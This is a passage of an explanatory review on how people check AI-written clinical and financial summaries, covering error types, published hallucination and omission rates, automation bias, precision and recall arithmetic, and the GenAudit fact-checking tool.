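# Human review of AI-written summaries in finance and medicine: tools that show evidence and suggest corrections

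## The review task, the errors and the measures

Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write summaries that people have to act on. A family doctor gets a paragraph on a patient's last two years before an appointment. A hospital doctor gets a draft of the discharge summary, which the next doctor will read to learn what happened during the stay. An investment analyst gets a page on a company's quarterly results. Most statements in these drafts are correct, but a few are wrong, so hospitals and financial firms ask a person to check the draft before anyone relies on it, sometimes because a rule requires it.

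The reviewer is the person who checks the summary, and the source is the record, report or table the summary is based on. Software can help the reviewer find the right passage in the source, mark statements that look wrong, or propose a correction. The value of this help has to be measured, because a good hint can lead reviewers to a mistake they would have missed, but a bad one can make them accept a mistake they would have caught alone, and all hints take time to read.

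### What a full check costs

For each statement in the summary, the reviewer finds the relevant part of the source and compares the two. In a patient record, that part may be in a nurse's note, a laboratory table or a letter from another hospital. In an earnings report, the reviewer traces a figure to its table and checks that the row, quarter and unit match. The accounting basis must match too, because companies often publish an "adjusted" profit next to the official one. The reviewer then has to read the rest of the source for anything important that the summary omits. The reviewer has a sound basis for accepting, editing or rejecting the draft only after both checks.

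Searching for missing content takes the most time, because the reviewer has to read the whole source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital stays whose notes came to 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per stay. Family doctors often deal with shorter records, but reading them still takes a while. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven family doctors wrote 70 simulated records of ten consultations each and then summarized one another's. They needed a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds just to read a record and take it in, and a standard British appointment lasts ten minutes. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced its summary in 16 seconds, but a doctor who checks that summary against the full record still spends about seven minutes reading.

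A discharge summary is a more promising case. Writing one takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, in Healthcare Purchasing News. The doctor who treated the patient already knows much of what belongs in it, so reading an AI draft carefully could still save time. In medical imaging, however, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) found mixed effects on time when they reviewed 101 studies of AI-written reports in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. In one study of brain scans, AI help cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but AI drafts of the report's conclusions increased editing time.

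### Four kinds of error

The clearest error is a contradiction, where the source has one value and the summary has another. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on a GPT-4 summary tool inside Epic, a widely used hospital record system. One physician noticed that a narrowing of the aortic valve was "moderate" in the summary, though the cardiologist had called it "severe". A financial equivalent would be summarizing an operating margin as rising when it fell from 14% to 12% in the report.

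An evidence link connects a statement in the summary to the passage or table cell that should support it. It makes contradictions easy to spot by putting the two versions side by side, but only if it leads to the right passage. If the record also holds an older heart scan with a milder grade, a link to that scan makes the wrong grade in the summary look right. Small changes in certainty are harder to spot, even with the correct passage open. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy". Some statements also need arithmetic to check. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, the model got the patient's age wrong in a third of 25 German summaries, and even with a link to the date of birth, the reviewer would still have had to calculate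 the age.

An unsupported addition is a claim with no counterpart in the source. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, describe a GPT-4 summary that included follow-up appointments in rheumatology and neurology that the doctor's note did not mention. In finance, a summary might attribute a rise in sales to demand in Asia when the company gave no reason. For these errors, the tool either finds nothing to link to or links to a passage on the same topic that does not contain the claim. A missing link is a useful warning, but a weaker one than a visible contradiction, because the search may have missed a supporting passage.

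Wrong attribution means that a real fact is assigned to the wrong patient, date, unit or period. For example, a summary may list an old medication as current (another example from Mukundan and colleagues) or give revenue for the nine months to September as revenue for the third quarter. Confusing left and right is a variant of this error. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covered reports on stroke procedures, the wrong side of a blood vessel made up about 45% of all hallucinations (statements without support in the source). Evidence links are most misleading for wrong attribution because the linked passage may contain the drug and dose, or the linked cell the number, while the date is at the top of the note or the unit is in the table's header. Unless the tool also displays the date or unit, the link may reassure the reviewer about a false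 statement.

These errors all produce unsupported statements, meaning statements that the source contradicts or does not contain. A summary can also omit important information. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, a physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was recorded in one of the source notes. Similarly, a summary for investors might report a record profit without mentioning that half of it came from the sale of a building. Evidence links can't expose omissions, because the summary contains no statement to attach them to. As Lin and colleagues put it, there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". A tool for detecting omissions has to start from the source, identify the important sentences, and look for each of them in the summary.

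### Error rates in clinical summaries

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models and tasks explain part of this spread, and so do differences in how studies count hallucinations.

The hallucination rate depends on whether errors are counted by sentence or by summary. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, reported in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Williams and colleagues counted by summary and got a hallucination rate of 42%, almost thirty times as high. The two results are close when compared on the same unit. Going by the number in Kahl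 and colleagues, the 12,999 sentences came from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. If the hallucinations fell on sentences at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one.

Error rates also depend on how errors are defined. That 42% comes from a study by Williams and colleagues, in which two emergency-medicine residents compared each of 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original note. They found contradictions in 10% of the summaries, additions (hallucinations) in 42% and omissions in 47%, and no errors in 33%. But identifying details had been removed from the notes, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations were GPT-4's guesses at the missing words. A model working from the real record would not face those gaps. One of these guesses, that a migraine patient's vertigo was "likely due to a stroke", was also the most dangerous error in the study.

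It is also unclear whether an inference should count as an error. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, the model named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, for a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The raters counted this as a hallucination because nobody on the call had used the term, although many doctors would have drawn the same conclusion. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects to such strict counts, arguing that medical inference is different from fabrication.

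Omission counts are even less settled. The physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study commented on 147 summaries and mentioned 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. However, they wrote free comments and did not check every statement, so any hallucination they missed would not be counted. Their tool could also take in only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), too few for many patients' notes. Lin and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 hospital stays. Their software proposed up to ten possible omissions per summary, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.64 of them on average. Reviewers will naturally find more omissions when given a list of candidates than when commenting on whatever they notice.

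In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label errors in summaries that the open model Llama 3.3 wrote for five medical tasks. GPT-5 marked 4.4% to 8.5% of the summary sentences as unsupported and 9.3% to 61% of the source sentences as omitted. The 61% comes from discharge records about ten times as long as their summaries. No summary that short could have included so much of its source, so the figure probably reflects the labelling rule more than the model's performance.

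Doctors' own summaries contain mistakes too, so zero errors is the wrong standard. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians rated narratives of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's narratives (GPT-4 Turbo, according to Mukundan and colleagues) and 1.82 in the doctors'. A single error was about equally harmful in both. Shemtob and colleagues found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', but the records were simulated and the summaries were only about 100 words long.

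The largest of these comparisons, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), used ratings of 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Correctness scores were similar, but GPT-4o scored somewhat lower than the physicians on completeness. The raters noticed no hallucinations, but they could not see the full record, and without it a plausible invention is hard to tell from a fact. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result from New York. Residents had ten minutes with the record and three minutes to edit. Senior doctors then compared the edited texts and still found more invented content in those that had started as AI drafts.

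On balance, summaries from these models seem to contain somewhat more errors than doctors' own, and most of the errors are minor. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so a hospital using a newer one would do better to measure its own error rate. Error rates for summaries of earnings reports need to be measured separately, because those reports contain tables and figures for different periods.

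### Recall, precision and the base rate

The base rate is how common errors are in the text before anyone checks it. Recall is the share of all errors that a reviewer or a tool finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 summaries of 20 statements each, and 1% of the statements are wrong. That makes 200 errors in 20,000 statements. A reviewer with 60% recall finds 120 of the errors and misses 80. A tool that raises recall to 80% reduces the missed errors to 40, which halves the number that reach patients or clients. If the errors fall at random, about 82% of the summaries contain none, so the reviewer's attention can easily fade.

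Now add an automatic checker that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound statements. This sounds like a good checker. It raises 180 true alarms, and 5% of the 19,800 sound statements gives another 990 false ones. Precision is 180 out of 1,170, or about 15%. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ among sound statements,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

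Catching every error would raise the checker's precision to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate $f$ from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Precision also rises when the summarizer makes more errors. If 4.4% to 8.5% of sentences were unsupported, as in the *CARE* data, the same checker with $f$ at 5% would have a precision of 45% to 63%. A precision figure from one hospital or model is therefore of little use to a buyer in predicting precision at another hospital or with another model.

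A checker with 15% precision can still be useful. Its flags cover about 6% of the statements and contain 90% of the errors, so someone who would otherwise read everything has far less to read. But after a run of false alarms, a reviewer may start to dismiss correct flags, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged statements will miss all 20 errors that the checker didn't flag.

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. A reviewer with a checking tool can misjudge two AI outputs, the summary and the tool's assessment of it. A reviewer who deletes a correct allergy entry because of a false alarm has relied too little on the summary and too much on the tool. Many cases of over-reliance come from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own checking or contrary evidence. Huang and colleagues warn that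 automation bias reduces verification, especially when verification is complex, as it surely is with a record of 580 sentences.

An experiment can separate these effects only if it includes cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, and the experimenters know which are which. Otherwise, reviewers who often agree with the tool could be judging well or just accepting whatever it suggests. Measuring recall also requires knowing all the errors first. Experimenters can plant unsupported statements or have experts check every sentence for them, but the total number of omissions depends on what the experts consider important.

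### Evidence, verdicts and edits

Tools differ in how much judgment they leave to the reviewer. In the earlier heart valve example, the cardiologist wrote "severe" in the note, but the summary has "moderate".

A tool that shows evidence opens the source document, such as a cardiologist's note, at the relevant line so that the reviewer can compare it with the summary. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that links key details in summaries of heart-failure patients' records to the source documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed the record faster, with no loss of accuracy. The reviewer still has to read the linked passage, so the time saved comes from not having to search for it.

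A tool that gives a verdict marks "moderate" as unsupported. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, split 104 summaries into 3,786 small factual claims, about 36 per summary, and tested each against the patient record with numerical and logical rules. Bedi and colleagues' software puts red flags on doubtful summary sentences and blue flags on source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. It is one of the few designs that also address omissions. A correct verdict saves the reviewer more time than a source passage does, but a wrong one gives the reviewer no reason to doubt it unless the tool also shows the evidence.

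The third option is a suggested edit, a deletion or replacement that the reviewer accepts or rejects. For example, the tool strikes out "moderate" and offers "severe". This takes the least work, but a bad edit can put a new error into a correct sentence. Many tools combine all three options, so an experiment that compares a full tool with no tool cannot show which part made the difference.

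## Physicians checking AI drafts without a checking tool

How much a checking tool can help depends on how many errors reviewers already catch without one. The most direct measurement comes from AI-drafted replies to patients, not summaries. Many patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and in some clinics a language model drafts the reply for the doctor to edit and send. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

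### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging*, which appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, changed whatever needed changing and "sent" the result. Four of the drafts contained errors:

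- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child, and one physician corrected all four drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians, on average, missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, so recall was about one third.

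Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those replies as checked.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians still called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 14 considered them accurate. Their good opinion of the set as a whole is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had none of these errors. But 15 physicians also said the drafts were safe to use, and 15 (not necessarily the same ones) had just let the reply about the sick child go out uncorrected.

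The miss rates are imprecise because there were only 20 participants. For an error that 13 physicians missed, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 43% to 82%. Four errors are also too few to tell which kinds are hardest to catch. The physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work because the patients were fictitious, or more carefully because researchers were going to look at their edits.

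A more basic problem is that no physicians answered the same messages without AI. Some might have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without a draft, so the study can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. The misspelled medication is more clearly due to the draft, since a physician writing from scratch would have had to make the same typo.

The exact miss rate probably doesn't carry over to summaries. Errors in summaries should be harder to find, because a hospital stay may come with hundreds of sentences of notes, while a physician can compare a patient's short message with the draft in a minute or two. On the other hand, the two most dangerous errors in the drafts were failures of medical judgment, while a reviewer can catch many summary errors just by comparing the summary with the notes. The general finding does carry over: experienced doctors who read a fluent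 draft intending to correct it can miss serious errors most of the time.

### Why the physicians may have missed them

Biro and colleagues suggest several causes, which Medical Economics lists. They include automation bias, confirmation bias, where a physician accepts a draft because it agrees with a first impression, and functional fixedness, where a plausible diagnosis on the screen keeps other diagnoses from coming to mind. Burnout and workload may also make physicians less diligent. The researchers note that most of the drafts were fine, which may have led to a "vigilance decrement", a decline in attention when there is rarely anything to find.

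The experiment did not test any of these. Testing the last one would require giving one group many faulty drafts and another group few, then comparing how often each group missed the same errors.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one trial out of a hundred. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among expert radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed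 a much higher percentage of these cancers in normal screening than in that session.

These experiments resemble text review more closely than classic vigilance research does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in vigilance experiments watch for signals that soon disappear, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A draft stays on the screen too, but a reviewer also has to understand it and compare it with a source, and neither experiment involved reading.

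Rarity is also unlikely to explain most of the misses in Biro and colleagues' study. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, which is far from rare, and 18 messages make a short session. At that frequency, the people in Wolfe's laboratory would have missed perhaps one target in eight, while the physicians missed two in three, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. If rarity does matter for text, physicians at work would do worse than those in the simulation wherever fewer than 22% of drafts are faulty.

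The evidence for automation bias is stronger, although it also comes from mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Wrong suggestions were not rare here either, and the radiologists still followed many of them. Fluent, confident text might be even more persuasive than a suggested rating, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

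### How much clinicians say they check

The physicians in the simulation were asked to review every draft, but at work, people may not read the whole draft. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, and their main tasks were referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries, so the survey is more directly about summaries than the simulation was.

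On average, the regular users said they checked 70% of AI outputs line by line before entering them into the record. If errors were equally common in checked and unchecked outputs, even perfect checking would catch only 70% of the errors. Nearly two thirds of the regular users (36 of the 56) had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

Nobody observed the checking, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are, so the true share may be lower. The other 30% may include users who check a discharge summary thoroughly but only skim a translation of a routine letter, and the survey can't separate them from complacent users. The survey also had no question about whether unchecked text went into the record unchanged.

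Users who trusted the accuracy of AI more checked less, though the correlation was moderate (−0.31). Those who had come across a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the rest. Bad experiences may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors, and a single survey can't establish which came first. Users' trust was limited, averaging 44 out of 100, and 73% worried about factual errors. Only about one in five knew of any guidance from their institution on using AI.

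### How much editing a draft needs

If drafts need heavy editing, a review thorough enough to be safe may take more time than the draft saves. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the amount of editing. The Dartmouth team worked with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system and kept a small part for testing.

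Their method compares the AI draft with a reply that a clinician wrote. A language model searches the draft for content that matches each sentence of the reply. The clinician would have to add any sentence without a match and delete anything left over in the draft. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of the draft that the clinician would keep and the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The matching model agreed with human experts 96% of the time.

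The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what clinicians usually cover, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. Clinicians would have kept only 20% of the text in its drafts, but the drafts contained 43% of what they wanted to say. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret scores like this as about 25% less editing than starting from scratch.

The human comparison was also low. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they would write that a low score is weak evidence that a draft is wrong. The score is also based on the assumption that clinicians edit each draft until it matches the reply they would have written themselves, which the physicians in the simulation plainly did not do. No clinician edited a draft in the Dartmouth study, so it estimates how much editing would be needed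 to turn a draft into the clinician's preferred reply, not how much editing clinicians actually do.

The more useful finding for reviewers is that the drafts rarely ask about symptoms or medication. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

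The draft about the sick child also gave a plausible answer when the patient needed something else. A reviewer may check every sentence of such a draft and find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the reviewer must first think about what the reply should contain, and a finished draft makes that step easy to skip. Prompting can help with this gap. When the researchers told the models which topics clinicians cover, the share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%.

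It is still unclear whether drafts save time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors edit less than 30% of it. He also says colleagues have the impression that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but the study did not time anyone. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, almost always had to edit the ones they did use, and did not consistently save time. This frequent editing suggests that drafts may go out unedited less often in practice than in the simulation. However, some edited drafts in the simulation still contained the error.

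### The evidence that review works

However, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, bases its case for human review on a well-known result, a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If doctors could achieve that reduction with AI summaries, they would have much less need for checking tools.

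The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They collected 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organizations had dictated in 2016, and compared three versions of each note with a careful transcription of the recording. The first version came straight from the speech-recognition software. A professional medical transcriptionist then corrected it, a step O'Kane and colleagues do not mention, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, not shares of errors.

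| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 427, or 91%. The physicians then reduced it by another 20, about half of what was left. The physicians reduced errors of all kinds by 29%. These are net figures, because reviewers can also introduce errors, and the transcriptionists had presumably already fixed the easiest ones. Still, the physicians' reduction of about half is much closer to the one third in the simulation than the headline figure suggests.

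Transcriptionists also have a very different task from someone checking an AI summary. They correct text for a living, and the recording they work from follows the same order as the note, so they never have to search for the right passage. Errors were common, at 7.4 per 100 words, and 96% of the uncorrected notes had at least one. Many were obvious from the text alone, such as "cereal" for "serial", or a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. Others read smoothly, as when the software turned the transplant drug Rapamune into the heart drug verapamil, or inserted a "no" before the mention of a bile duct blockage. Most errors in a language model's summary also read smoothly, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note may get less scrutiny than a rough one.

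The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study had dictated the notes themselves, so unlike many readers of AI summaries, they knew what they had meant to say. Yet some of them seem to have barely read the notes before signing them. Where a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Physicians signed sixteen notes with these marks still in them, even though the marks showed exactly where to look. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

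## GenAudit: evidence and suggested edits side by side

GenAudit, a free research tool, marks doubtful words in a summary, suggests a correction and highlights the source sentences that support the rest of the statement. The question marks in the dictated notes only showed physicians where to look. *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports how many errors people caught with and without the tool, a comparison few developers of correction tools have made.

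### From numbered sentences to a suggested edit

GenAudit checks one summary sentence at a time. It numbers every sentence in the source and gives a language model the numbered source and the summary up to and including the sentence being checked. The model needs the earlier summary sentences to work out who "he" is or which drug "it" refers to. The model then lists the numbers of the source sentences that support the summary sentence and writes a corrected version with as few changes as possible.

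One training example uses a Wikipedia article about the actor Micheal Ward. The summary lists his films as "Blue Story" (2018) and "The Old Guard" (2020). Sentence 18 of the article mentions "Blue Story", and the model should cite that sentence and shorten the statement to "His films include 'Blue Story'."

The edit deletes the wrong year when it could have corrected it, since sentence 17 of the article is about 2019 and sentence 18 places the film in the same year. The deletion removes the error but makes the statement less informative. The edit also removes "The Old Guard" without settling whether Ward was in it, because GenAudit only tests whether the source supports a statement. Reviewers usually want this test, because a summary of a medical record shouldn't include a diagnosis that isn't in the record, even a plausible one.

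GenAudit shows the source on the left and the summary on the right. Unsupported words appear in red and any replacement in green, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each edit. Hovering over a marker beside a summary sentence highlights the evidence in the source, and clicking the marker scrolls to it. The reviewer can also rewrite the text and run the check again. Like other tools that start from the summary, GenAudit can't show what the summary leaves out.

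### Training on Wikipedia summaries

The training data, called USB, consists of Wikipedia articles and their summaries. Each summary has a first version that may contain unsupported content and a second version in which human annotators removed the errors with minimal edits. The annotators also linked each sentence of the second version to the smallest set of article sentences that fully supported it. A model trained on these examples learns to find evidence and correct errors at the same time.

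Krishna and colleagues trained six open models on 94% of this data and kept the rest for selecting and testing them. On the test articles, Google's Flan-UL2 found 76% of the wrong words with 87% precision. GPT-4, given only four examples in its prompt, found 38% with 64% precision. Flan-UL2 had trained on thousands of edits in exactly this style, so the comparison shows the value of that training more than the two models' general ability.

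GenAudit's training inputs were limited to 3,050 tokens. When an article was too long, the researchers used the annotators' links to find and drop sections that supported nothing in the summary. Those links don't exist for a new summary. A hospital stay with 580 sentences of notes would almost certainly exceed the limit, so GenAudit would first need a search step to select passages, which could miss the right one. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so this is a limit of the 2024 version more than of the design.

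### Tests on eight models and three kinds of documents

Wikipedia articles differ from the documents most reviewers work with, and people had written the summaries in the training data. Krishna and colleagues therefore tested the Flan-UL2 version on AI summaries of 30 BBC news articles, 30 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and 30 Reddit posts. Eight models, ranging from the small open model Falcon-7B to GPT-4, summarized each document. Two freelance proofreaders and fact-checkers then accepted the edits that fixed real errors, rejected the others, and corrected any errors the tool had missed.

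| Documents | Wrong words in the summaries | Recall | Precision | Sentences with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4.5% | 55% | 99% | 93% |
| Clinical conversations | 2.7% | 44% | 91% | 81% |
| Reddit posts | 4.9% | 23% | 92% | 87% |
| All | 4.0% | 40% | 95% | 86% |

Recall and precision here are measured by word. GenAudit missed most of the wrong words, but nearly all the words it flagged were wrong. Its precision was high even though errors were rare, because it flagged fewer than one in a thousand correct words. Depending on which model wrote the summary, recall ranged from 24% (Mistral-7B) to 57% (GPT-4), and precision from 79% (Gemini Pro) to 100% (GPT-4).

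In 1,000 words of clinical summaries, about 27 words would be wrong. GenAudit would flag 12 of them, along with one correct word, and miss the other 15. A reviewer would have good reason to take its flags seriously, but not to treat the rest of the text as checked. In one summary, GenAudit correctly flagged a claim GPT-4 had added, that a patient with blood sugar problems had recently been eating more unhealthily. The doctor had mentioned chocolate as a possible cause.

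The evidence was also less complete for clinical conversations. For 19% of the summary sentences, the highlighted passages were not enough to decide whether the sentence was right, compared with 7% for news. One possible reason is that a patient's "yes" means little without the doctor's question. The transcripts are also short, averaging about 52 sentences in the version of the dataset that Bedi and colleagues used. The results are therefore encouraging for summaries of a single visit but provide little evidence about summaries of a whole hospital record.

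Replacements were less reliable than flags because the model could correctly identify a wrong word and still suggest the wrong substitute. The annotators accepted 78% of replacements overall and 89% of clinical ones, but the percentages are consistent with as few as 55 replacements in total, so this difference may be due to chance. Most edits were deletions, with about nine words removed for every word added. In the earlier heart valve example, deleting "moderate" would remove the error but leave the next doctor without a severity grade.

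The annotators saw GenAudit's suggestions while they decided what counted as an error. The true precision is below 95% if they accepted some bad edits, and the true recall is below 40% if they overlooked errors that the tool had missed. Both annotators reviewed the same third of the documents, and their agreement on which words to change was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

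Krishna and colleagues also used these annotations to score GPT-4 as the checker. It found 41% of the wrong words, about as many as Flan-UL2, but its precision was only 29%. Most of its extra flags probably came from rewriting too much, since its edits added 8.8% to the length of the text, compared with 0.2% for Flan-UL2. Some may have been real errors that the annotators overlooked.

### More errors found, many more false alarms

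A hospital might accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed errors. Krishna and colleagues developed an algorithm for this purpose, called thresholded editing. It relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. If the model copies a word into its revision with a low probability, it came close to changing that word. The algorithm makes some of these near-changes:

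1. The model writes its usual revision of the sentence.
2. The software reads through the revision until it reaches a token with a probability at or below a chosen threshold, $\tau$.
3. It swaps that token for the most probable alternative and has the model write the rest of the sentence from there.
4. It compares the new version with the old one, keeps the change at that position and discards any later differences.
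5. It moves past the change and continues to the end of the sentence.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to copying "moderate" and 0.3 to "severe". The software keeps "moderate" if the threshold is 0.5, but tries "severe" if it is 0.7. It then writes out the rest of the sentence, so that a replacement can span several words, and discards the later differences, so that one doubtful word doesn't cause a complete rewrite.

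Raising the threshold increased recall on the annotated summaries from about 40% to 60% but reduced precision from 95% to 40%. For every 100 wrong words, GenAudit then flags 150 words ($60/0.40$) instead of about 42 ($40/0.95$), and the 108 extra flags contain only 20 more wrong words. This is still much better than flagging extra words at random, which would reduce precision to 28% while raising recall to only 43%.

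At the average error rate of 4%, 150 flags per 100 wrong words means 60 flagged words in every 1,000, which is still a small part of the text. The suggested edits are a greater risk because the algorithm always tries a different word, so a false alarm usually comes with a change to correct text. If a reviewer accepted all the correct edits and 23% of the additional false ones, the new errors would cancel out the additional corrections. Krishna and colleagues tested the higher thresholds only against the annotations, not with reviewers, so we don't know how many bad edits people would accept. For a high-recall setting, it might be safer to show the flag and the evidence without the replacement.

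### Reviewers with and without GenAudit

To test whether the tool helps people, Krishna and colleagues asked 23 candidates to check two news summaries each, one with GenAudit and one without. They hired the four who did best. These four then checked 96 summaries, with three minutes for each, and saw GenAudit's evidence and suggested edits for half of them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the summaries of BBC articles, but it made too few errors for a useful experiment, so the researchers had it add some. They told it to make subtle changes to at most five or six words, such as replacing a name with another from the same article. This also gave them a list of the errors, so they could calculate recall without depending on annotators to find them.

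The four reviewers found 62.2% of the wrong words without GenAudit and 79.4% with it, so the share they missed fell by almost half, from 37.8% to 20.6%. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.02), but the test compared groups of summaries and included only four reviewers.

This is good evidence that such a tool can help careful people under time pressure, but weaker evidence about doctors or analysts. The four reviewers were the best of 23, and less skilled reviewers might gain more from the tool or follow it more blindly. The reviewers knew their job was to find errors, and the researchers had added errors to the summaries, so they didn't have to stay alert through long runs of correct text. News articles also require much less searching than a patient record and less calculation than a set of accounts.

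The three-minute limit also affects the comparison, because reviewers without the tool might have caught up if given five minutes. The experiment did not measure how long they would take to reach the same recall. Krishna and colleagues also do not report the reviewers' precision. Recall alone would give a reviewer who accepted every suggestion credit for the correct ones, with no penalty for damaging correct text.

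### Did the reviewers still look for other errors?

An overall gain can hide over-reliance. A reviewer with GenAudit can find an error because the tool flagged it, or find one that the tool missed. If $d$ is the share of errors that the tool flags, $a$ the share of those flags that the reviewer accepts, and $u$ the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer finds, then

$$\text{overall recall} = ad + u(1-d).$$

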